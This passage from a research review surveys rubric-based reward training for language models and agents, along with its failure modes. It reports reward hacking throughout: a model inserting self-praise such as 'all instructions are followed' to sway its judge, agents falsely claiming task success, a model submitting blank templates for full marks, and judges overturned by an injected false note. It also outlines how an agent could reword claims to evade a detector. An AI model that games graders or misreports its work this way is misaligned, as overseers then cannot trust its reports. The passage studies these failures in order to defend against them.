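| No incorrect content | absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

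Overall, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to an answer.

Across training, answers to the same prompt that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the policy probably made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable.

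Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they leave a direct test, training on rubrics with more absence criteria, to future work. They note that their results were milder on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and overall quality fell by only 0.24. But this is little evidence about the balance of a training rubric, because the same policy wrote the HealthBench answers after training on the same lopsided rubrics, and the panel rated them without seeing any rubric. The smaller drop must come from something else, such as the questions.

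Judge error still made the decline in quality worse. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the same reversal differently, attributing it mostly to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by adding easy extras. If that is right, the same criteria should do less damage when the reward combines them in another way.

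The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, called dimensions, before training. In medical triage these might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests, and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a dimension's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in dimension $I_k$, the reward is

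$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Each dimension also has a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail that dimension whatever else it contains. A language model rewrites each group as a single description that ends with its failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict on each description.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric, and appropriateness is the score on the separate criteria written by physicians. Both are averages over three training runs:

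| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. These results are good evidence that the sum matters, but weaker evidence for ProRubric in particular, because a single overall rating did just as well without grouping, and the 2.3 points from the failure clauses are within the variation between runs.

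The paper's own tests show that missing criteria matter too. The researchers added a needless high-risk test to the untrained model's answers. Under the weighted sum, this raised the reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. When the original criteria were grouped, the same addition lowered the reward by 1.4 points, and under ProRubric, which includes failure clauses, it lowered the reward by 5.8. So the two explanations are compatible, since the weighted sum rewards padding and a rubric without criteria for what to leave out doesn't penalize it.

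ProRubric didn't solve the problem. Its policy remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness and wrote answers of about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The reward still adds up the scores for each dimension, so extra material can raise it.

An agent's rubric would need careful grouping, because large groups take away partial credit. Suppose the shop's rubric has one group for the data (rows loaded and duplicates removed) and another for the report (the other three criteria). Attempts C, E and F would score 0.4, and the other three would score 0. With all five criteria in one group, the rubric would become the all-or-nothing rule, and all six attempts would score 0. When the researchers in the medical experiments merged all the dimensions into one, about two thirds of the groups of answers likewise received identical rewards.

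### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward less reliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria each time. It always keeps at least three criteria and scores all answers to a prompt on the same ones, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

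The experiments again concern written answers to medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for Qwen3-8B peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores:

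| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both fields, a policy trained without dropout and stopped at its peak would have scored higher than the dropout policies did in steps 400 to 600. However, identifying the peak requires paying for the stronger judge or finding a substitute for it.

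The science result is more convincing, since both dropout rates also helped the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter policies on science. The medical gains could be noise. At 4 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but when Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the dropout run, it scored 23.1. They ran almost every other setting only once.

Another tested version, block dropout, drops similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the policy is usually still rewarded for meeting it. Dropping them as a block removes that reward 50% of the time. In the reported comparisons, block dropout added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late scores. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but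 in the earlier pair of runs for that setting, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

The reason dropout works is uncertain. On average, it leaves the direction of the advantages unchanged, at least before they are divided by the standard deviation. But it adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion shortcuts, though they offer this only as an intuition.

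Dropout doesn't help with faults that the rubric omits. A rubric that never mentions the shop's original records won't protect them, whichever criteria are dropped at each step. Dropout also removes credit for honest work along with credit for false claims. In a step that leaves out "duplicates removed", attempt F earns nothing for its claim, but attempt E earns nothing for its script either.

### Attacking the rubric before training

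Another approach is to look for the missing criteria in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, built a system that tries to cheat each rubric and then repairs it:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. The judge checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the fault is there and substantially harms the answer.
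3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the fault.
4. The judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

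The researchers measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy averaged 77.1% over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. It fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote an answer without a deliberate fault. In one of the test suites, the number of criteria per rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

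The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. Across five measures for each model, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases, though often by small margins. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% using the best competing rubrics. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the results that control for length and style indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems fair, since they didn't track hacking during training.

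The method finds only faults that the attacker generates and the quality judge detects. It could also be harder to apply to agents, because a trajectory includes the environment's responses. An attacker can write a bad answer in one call, but to produce a bad trajectory it would have to run the task badly on purpose or make up tool outputs that a real environment might never return.

### Writing new criteria during training

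The policy's own answers are a better guide to its faults than an attacker's guesses. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used these answers to extend human-written rubrics, which they noticed mostly describe what an ideal answer contains. For example, a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide might give full marks for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes irrelevant chemistry would score the same as one that doesn't.

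At each step, their method takes eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other from either the original model or the policy just before the update. A language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria, such as one against needless enumeration.

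The paper gives a mathematical reason for filling gaps. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the training update under the complete list and $g_R$ the update under the rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

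Here $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, and the square root depends on the policy $\pi_\theta$. The more weight the missing criteria have, the further the update can be from the right one. This is only an upper limit on the error, so adding a criterion doesn't guarantee a better update. The argument also assumes that the judge applies the listed criteria correctly.

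The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer general requests and compared several ways of adding criteria:

| Training | Fixed human rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, length-controlled | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
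| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Training on the human rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but didn't improve the length-controlled rate. The model had apparently learned to win by writing longer answers, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy did. Adding criteria from pairs raised the length-controlled rate by a modest 2.4 to 3.5 points, which is probably a fairer measure of their benefit than the roughly 8-point gain in the uncontrolled comparison.

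*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes a report with citations. For each question, a language model searches the web and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout training. At every step, the model also reads the agent's latest attempts, including what they found, and proposes positive criteria for useful content that the rubric lacks and negative ones for bad habits. One such habit was copying passages word for word from sources, which makes the citations look precise.

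To stop the list of criteria from growing, the method scores the group on every new criterion and discards any on which all the attempts get the same score, since GRPO can't learn from these. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most. As a result, a fault that every attempt shares goes unpunished until at least one attempt avoids it.

Training without the new criteria left the agent's average score on three benchmarks up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The full recipe raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the fixed criteria and the rest of the training probably account for most of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't separate the negative criteria from the positive ones, so some of the benefit could come from rewarding newly discovered facts rather than penalizing faults.

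### The trouble with a moving target

Changing the rubric makes it harder to game but also makes progress harder to measure. If an agent scores 0.6 in week one and 0.6 in week two, it may have learned nothing, or it may have improved while the criteria got harder. A rising score could just mean the new criteria are easier. The pass rates on *DRACO*'s dynamic rubrics had this problem. Shao, Asai and colleagues likewise found that a higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark results.

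A rubric that changes between training steps is mainly a problem for measurement. Every attempt in a GRPO group is scored on the same criteria, so the advantages remain meaningful. The obvious solution is to train on changing criteria and measure progress on fixed ones. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress with human rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, and Yang, Guo and colleagues always evaluate on complete rubrics.

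However, a fixed rubric can miss the improvements that the new criteria were meant to produce. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, criteria from single answers and criteria from pairs led to almost the same score on the human rubrics (62.9 and 62.7 with the original model), but their AlpacaEval win rates, without length control, were 48.1% and 54.0%. A fixed rubric is therefore useful for checking that the policy hasn't become worse at what it could already do, but evaluation also needs a comparison without a rubric, preferably one that controls for length.

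On this evidence, changing the rubric is worthwhile, though the measured gains are only a few points. The policy also has to commit a fault before anyone writes a criterion against it, and the criterion has no effect until some attempts avoid the fault. For an agent that can delete a customer's records, it makes more sense to have the reward penalize the most serious faults from the start.

### Forbidden actions for agents

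*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system called SynthAgent. One language model generated 15,096 tasks with their own tools, and another simulated the tools and the user. Each task leaves out details that the agent has to ask for. The task's rubric lists subgoals, questions the agent should ask the user, and forbidden behaviours, such as rebooting the system during a database repair.

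The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ is the average of the share of subgoals reached, $N(\tau)$, and the share of required questions asked, $Q(\tau)$, unless the agent does something forbidden:

$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{I}(\tau)\cdot\frac{N(\tau) + Q(\tau)}{2}$$

The factor $\mathbb{I}(\tau)$ is 0 if the agent broke any of the prohibitions and 1 otherwise, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

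Suppose attempt E, which scored 0.6 among the original six attempts at the shop report, had overwritten the original records. If the rubric deducted 0.2 for this, E would score 0.4 and still have an advantage of +0.24, so training would slightly reinforce the overwriting along with everything else E did. If the rubric instead set E's score to 0, its advantage would be −1.57.

Under this rule, a judge that wrongly reports a violation wipes out the whole reward, and the judge here was a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. An agent that breaks a prohibition also scores the same as one that does nothing, so the reward doesn't favor harmless failure over a violation. A negative reward for violations would separate the two. The list also covers only what the rubric writer thought of, so an agent forbidden to reboot the system could delete the system's logs without losing any reward. But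 when an agent has few tools, dangerous actions may be easier to list than the faults of a written answer, because the rubric writer can go through the tools one by one. These tasks had about four tools each.

On seven test sets of multi-step tool use, scored by whether the agent left the environment in the correct state, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 42.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B, which its developers had already trained on synthetic tool-use data, averaged 36.0%. But Lyu and colleagues trained with new tasks, simulated users and a new reward together, and their main ablations remove the synthetic tasks or the missing details, not the prohibitions. It is therefore unclear how much the prohibitions contributed to these scores or whether they made the agents safer.

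## Claims of progress that sway the judge

An agent usually ends a task with a message about what it did. Attempt F at the shop report earned credit for removing duplicates through such a message alone. But the shop's manager also needs the message, because it may contain things the report doesn't show. Training therefore has to treat differently three kinds of text that all make a report longer:

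| Kind of text | Example from the shop report | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| Useful disclosure | "Fourteen orders appear in only one system. I counted them as unfulfilled." | The completion rate may be too low. |
| Padding | "The completion rate is an important measure of customer service." | Nothing new |
| Statement addressed to the grader | "This report fully meets every requirement." | The agent rates its own work highly. |

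You can't always tell from the wording which kind a sentence is. "I removed all the duplicates" is a useful disclosure in attempt E, which removed them, but an overclaim in attempt F. A length penalty would discourage all three kinds, including disclosures that no criterion asks for. Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), replies to test prompts became 33% shorter during training, while more of them met every criterion.

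### Self-praise in single replies

In early training runs by He and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick began to insert lines such as "all instructions are followed" into its replies, and this self-praise misled the judge. This is the clearest case of a model learning to address its grader, although the model was trained on single replies, not agent tasks.

In one of their more extreme sample replies, the prompt asked for a few jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the model added a note in brackets listing the requirements the joke met. It then announced a revision, repeated the whole set, and was partway through another copy when the sample ended.

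In response, the researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires the reply to be clean, without artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation". The second requires it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence, which should discourage endless rewriting. In the sample reply from training with these criteria, the model gives five jokes and stops.

The first criterion probably works better with the all-or-nothing reward that He and colleagues used than it would with partial credit. Under their reward, a reply gets nothing if the judge notices the self-praise. Suppose the shop's rubric were scored as a fraction and gained a sixth, equally weighted criterion against self-evaluation. A boast that fails this criterion but persuades the judge to mark one other as met would leave the score unchanged, and if it persuades the judge on two others, the score would rise by 1/6.

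The other response was to train the judge. Annotators judged every criterion for a set of replies and explained their verdicts. He and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Maverick on about 5,000 of these prompts, then applied reinforcement learning on about 14,000, rewarding the judge for the share of its verdicts that matched the human ones. The 2026 version of the paper gives three measures of the result:

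| Judge | Whole-rubric agreement (macro-F1) | Accuracy per criterion | F1 on unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.515 | 0.846 | 0.506 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.656 | 0.836 | 0.535 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 | 0.848 | 0.591 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.706 | 0.864 | 0.633 |

Whole-rubric agreement gives the judge credit for a prompt only if all its verdicts on that prompt are right. It rose from 0.515 to 0.728 even though accuracy on individual criteria barely changed. The last column may matter most for self-praise. It is high only if the judge rejects most unmet criteria without rejecting many that were met, and it improved by a modest 0.085.

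The evidence that these measures stopped the self-praise is qualitative. The researchers state that the added criteria "fully address this issue", but they support this with two sample replies and don't count how often the model praised itself with and without the criteria. They also rely on a sample instead of counts for the trained judge, and they leave an analysis of its false positives during training to future work. Their sample from training with that judge is a party invitation with no self-evaluation. It contains ten exclamation marks, although the prompt allowed only five, so a reply without self-praise can still break an instruction that a short program could check.

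### False success in released agents

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* provides the largest set of evidence for agents. It measures how often they show false success, meaning they claim to have completed a task when the environment state contradicts them. The agents are released models whose training rewards are not public, so the study can't show that rubric rewards taught them to make such claims.

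The larger of its two datasets contains 9,876 trajectories by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A program compares the final database with the one the task calls for, and 1,730 trajectories failed this check. Advani sorted the failures by matching their closing messages against two lists of phrases, one for claims of success (such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set") and one for admissions and handovers (such as "I cannot" and "transferred to a human"). A failure that matches only the first list is a false success, one that matches only the second is an honest failure, and the rest are ambiguous.

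| Domain | Trajectories | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of failures, and the 616 false successes make up about 6% of all trajectories. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims, but telecom could differ from the other domains in many ways. The share also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

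Human labels agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of 200 failures. However, the lists don't check whether the claimed action took place. Suppose an agent issues a refund that the company's policy forbids, then tells the customer that the refund "has been processed". The attempt fails because the database now contains a refund it shouldn't, but the message is true. The phrase lists would label it a false success. Some of the 616 cases may be accurate reports of the wrong action.

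The second dataset doesn't require interpreting language, because agents on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", along with attempts that ended without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed attempts, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their claims of success were false. The agents used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these rates are probably a poor guide to current agents.

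### How judges scored the claims

Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which together give each trajectory a failure score. Advani measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

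| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.529 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.560 |
| No agent prose at all | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| Full trajectory and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.529 |
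| Instruction to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.519 |

No setting exceeded 0.65. Removing the closing message helped slightly on average, as did removing all the agent's prose to leave only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results. The checklist made no difference, though it told the judge to verify five things, such as whether the tool results showed errors. The test had about 95 false and 105 real successes, so chance alone could move any of these figures by about 0.08, which makes the differences between settings weak evidence.

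The judges did nearly as poorly without misleading prose, so it can't be the whole explanation. Three of them also did little better when they received the full task specification, including the expected actions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the specification. These judges seem to have had trouble comparing a trajectory with its requirements, whatever the agent wrote.

The agent's wording did affect which failures the judges rated worst. When an attempt that falsely claimed success was paired with one that admitted failure, every judge in every setting gave the honest attempt the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. This isn't necessarily a mistake if the score only describes the task's outcome, because an admission is good evidence of failure, but it would be harmful in a training reward. Suppose all six attempts in a group fail equally badly, but three admit it and three claim success.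 If the judge gives the three that claim success a higher reward by any fixed amount, they get advantages of +1 and the three that admit failure get −1.

In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, without changing the tool calls. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 trajectories (24%). A policy that learned to write such reports would often gain from it, though most of the reports would not change the verdict.

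On AppWorld, where judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, the best AUROC was 0.54. This is much weaker evidence of a problem than it appears, because the test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures. The agent had failed its task in all 200 cases, so a perfect judge that said so with full confidence every time would score 0.5.

### What simple text classifiers learned

Advani also trained ordinary text classifiers to detect false success. The simplest one weights each word and pair of words. When the training and test data had no tasks in common, three types of classifier scored between 0.825 and 0.849 on τ²-bench, well above the best judge. On AppWorld, a classifier given only the sequence of calls scored 0.953.

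Part of the τ²-bench result may come from the labelling rule. Only false successes are required to contain one of the listed phrases, so a classifier gains accuracy by learning the list. The two strongest features of one classifier were "has been" and "successfully". Advani checked for this by removing the 30 strongest features, which lowered the score only from 0.940 to 0.939. A classifier given no closing messages still scored 0.924. But these scores appear to come from tests in which the same tasks occurred in both training and test data, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. When a classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, the average score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. A cleaner test would compare false successes only with real successes that use the same phrases.

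The AppWorld classifier's data contained only the 1,879 failures, so it predicted whether a failing agent would write "success" or "fail". A monitor needs to recognise a failed attempt among attempts that claimed success, which the classifier didn't have to do.

The claim that classifiers catch 4 to 8 times as many false successes as a judge also rests on an uneven comparison. Reviewing the highest-scoring 10% of trajectories catches 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, reviewing 10% of the trajectories can catch at most about 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. The AUROC figures don't have this problem, and they still favour the classifier.

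An agent could probably learn to evade such a classifier in training. It could easily replace "your refund has been processed" with "the money is back on your card", and an AppWorld agent could add a pointless call that changes something. The results on the rewritten messages hint at this. The rewriting had turned all 50 failures into false successes, but the classifier gave only 10 of them a score above 0.5, which means "false success". Advani counts those 10 as errors, but the classifier seems to have missed the other 40. Advani recommends using the classifiers to select trajectories for human review, which is safer than using them as a reward because the agent doesn't learn from the classifiers' mistakes.

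### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. The newest, Sonnet 4.5, was also the best. Later benchmarks suggest that judges have improved a good deal, especially when they can use tools. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 68.6% with a direct prompt and 80.9% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 with Codex graded Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks. It judged 28% of them fully completed in one grading run and 30% in another, while human graders judged 28% fully completed. Neither result separates false claims from other failures, though, and running a full agent to judge every training attempt would be expensive.

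A judge that can check the work can still be swayed by what others claim about it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly but still failed the agent.

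The two Claude judges in the study, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, made between 67% and 75% of these harmful changes after they had investigated and stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. More investigation would not obviously fix this, and both judges changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer.

An agent's own claim should sway the judge less than an expert's note, because the effect was about half as large when Brown and colleagues put the sentence in one of the agent's turns. On four of the five datasets, false claims of success overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure. On the fifth, a set of software issues called SWE-bench Verified, they overturned more. Asserting that something was true swayed the judge much more than asking it to check, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". If an agent's training rewards whatever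 convinces such a judge, the agent will likely learn to make confident assertions.

The researchers tried several remedies with Sonnet 4.6. The best was a single line telling the judge that any stated outcome in its input might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut harmful changes from 18% to 5% of the verdicts that had been correct, while requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement cut them only to 16%. But the warning also cut helpful changes, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. It could have a similar drawback with agents if it led the judge to discount honest admissions of failure along with false claims of success.

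Another approach is to learn from the judge's past mistakes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a language model revise a rubric by comparing the judge's verdicts with known outcomes. On new τ-bench trajectories, the judge wrongly passed 11.5% of failures with the revised rubric, compared with 17.3% with a generic one. The difference is only three trajectories, and the judge was a small, 7-billion-parameter model, so the approach is promising but not yet established.

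### Hiding the agent's account from the judge

Advani's results suggest that removing agents' claims before judging helps only slightly, if at all. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this more directly with coding agents by randomly varying whether the judge saw the agent's final message. On average, the message had no detectable effect on how often three judges accepted failed work, possibly because a judge that can see the code relies less on the message. The result may not hold for an agent that has learned during training what persuades its judge.

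An agent's work can also mislead a judge when the agent makes no claims about it. Li found that judges accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable, even after accounting for the task. This may be because stronger agents make more plausible mistakes. Hiding the agent's messages would not help with such mistakes, or with claims the agent makes elsewhere, such as in a script's printed output or a file name like "orders_without_duplicates".

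Hiding the agent's prose from the judge also has drawbacks. The judge has to read the shop report to decide whether the completion rate is right and all the sections are there. Other results are hard to see without a pointer. In tests of phone agents, Wang and colleagues found that judges sometimes rejected real successes because the result, such as an internal setting change, wasn't visible on the screen. The agent's message can't prove such a change, but it can show the judge where to check.

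The most serious problem is that an agent can then mislead the user without losing any reward. Even when the judge isn't fooled about the duplicates, attempt F's advantage is +0.24, so training would still slightly reinforce the hidden sentence. Suppose a second judge reads the message and applies a sixth criterion of equal weight, which requires that the message make no claim the trajectory contradicts. Only F fails it, and F's advantage drops to −0.89. Unlike a ban on self-evaluation, this criterion still lets the agent in E report that it removed the duplicates, and an agent that admits failure loses no reward for doing so.

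The difficulty is getting the judge to apply the criterion. In Mohammadi's customer-support tests, one reply ended with an invented claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The 14-billion-parameter judge went through all six steps, confirmed that each followed the procedure, and passed the attempt with a confidence of 0.92. In most of its other misses, the judge also discussed the reply without comparing it with the evidence.

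Mohammadi then changed the instruction while still showing the judge every step. The table gives the share of faulty trajectories that the judge flagged minus the share of matching correct ones, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Invented promises in the reply | Faults that left the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Check each step | 18 | 100 |
| Judge the reply | 26 | 69 |

When asked about the reply, the judge did slightly better on invented promises, which could be chance, but missed many faults in the steps. This is some reason to judge the steps and the reply in separate calls, but the call for the reply would need a better method than a general instruction to look at it. It could list each factual claim and search the trajectory for the action that supports it. For claims about which files an agent has read, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives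 the judge a measured record of those files alongside the agent's report.

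## Stub artifacts and checks that inspect the work

An agent can mislead a judge with the deliverable itself as well as with a message about it. A stub artifact has the expected form but lacks the required content or function. It might be a report with headings and no findings, or a software package whose functions return fixed values. Hiding the agent's messages from the judge doesn't help, because the stub is a real file. Three other kinds of deliverable can look much like one:

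| Deliverable | Example | Difference from a stub |
|---|---|---|
| Honest placeholder | A section of the shop report contains only "Not calculated: the second set of records would not open." | The reader can see that the work is missing. |
| Test mock | A programmer writes a fake payment service so that tests can run without charging anyone. | Everyone involved knows it is a stand-in, and the task allows it. |
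| Poor attempt | The agent calculates the completion rate from the wrong column. | The agent tried to do the work and made a mistake. |

A judge often can't detect these differences from the file alone, because they depend on what the agent disclosed, what the task allowed and how the agent made the file.

### A report with headings and no correct figure

Suppose attempt H at the shop report never opens the sales records. It saves a document in the right format with every required heading, a line of generic text under each, an empty table of orders, and an invented completion rate.

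A judge that reads the rubric literally could mark three of the five criteria as met. The report has all its sections, the format is right, and no order appears twice because the table contains no orders. H would then score 0.6. If H replaces attempt F in the original group, it gets an advantage of +1.22, while attempts A and B, which loaded every row, get −1.22.

The sections and the format are presence criteria, so an empty form can meet them. H also meets the only absence criterion, because an empty table contains nothing that could be wrong. If the judge gave no credit for the empty table, H's score would fall to 0.4, but its advantage would still be +0.24.

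One response is to score presence and correctness separately. For each criterion, the judge in *MetaRubric* (2026) separately scores whether the required content is present, whether it correctly meets the requirement, and whether the evidence supports it. H's invented rate should score well only on presence.

Reward code can have the same flaw as a literal judge. *CUA-Gym* (2026) generates training tasks for agents that operate computers, and uses a language model to write the code that checks each task. Early prototypes produced checks that tested only whether a file existed, so an empty file would have passed. The released system scans for such checks and rejects them before training.

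### Training runs that produced empty work

No published training run appears to show an agent learning to deliver stub files because a rubric rewarded them. The closest cases involve written answers and short programs.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose scientific ideas. A judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper and gave a reward of 1 for a match. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1. By then the model was submitting blank templates, with filler text in place of the reasoning and the answer. The judge filled in the missing idea from the real abstract and then counted it as a match. The researchers discovered this by reading samples that had earned full marks, and they fixed it by modifying the judge. A judge that grades an agent's files against a reference report could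 make a similar mistake if it reads an empty section and fills in the missing figure from the reference.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) used rubric rewards for written answers. During training, one of its models increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the task asked for, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with a judge that had to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for every content criterion it accepted. Requiring a quotation is an easy way to catch missing content, since a judge can't quote a derivation that isn't there. It would help less with H's invented completion rate, which the judge could quote.

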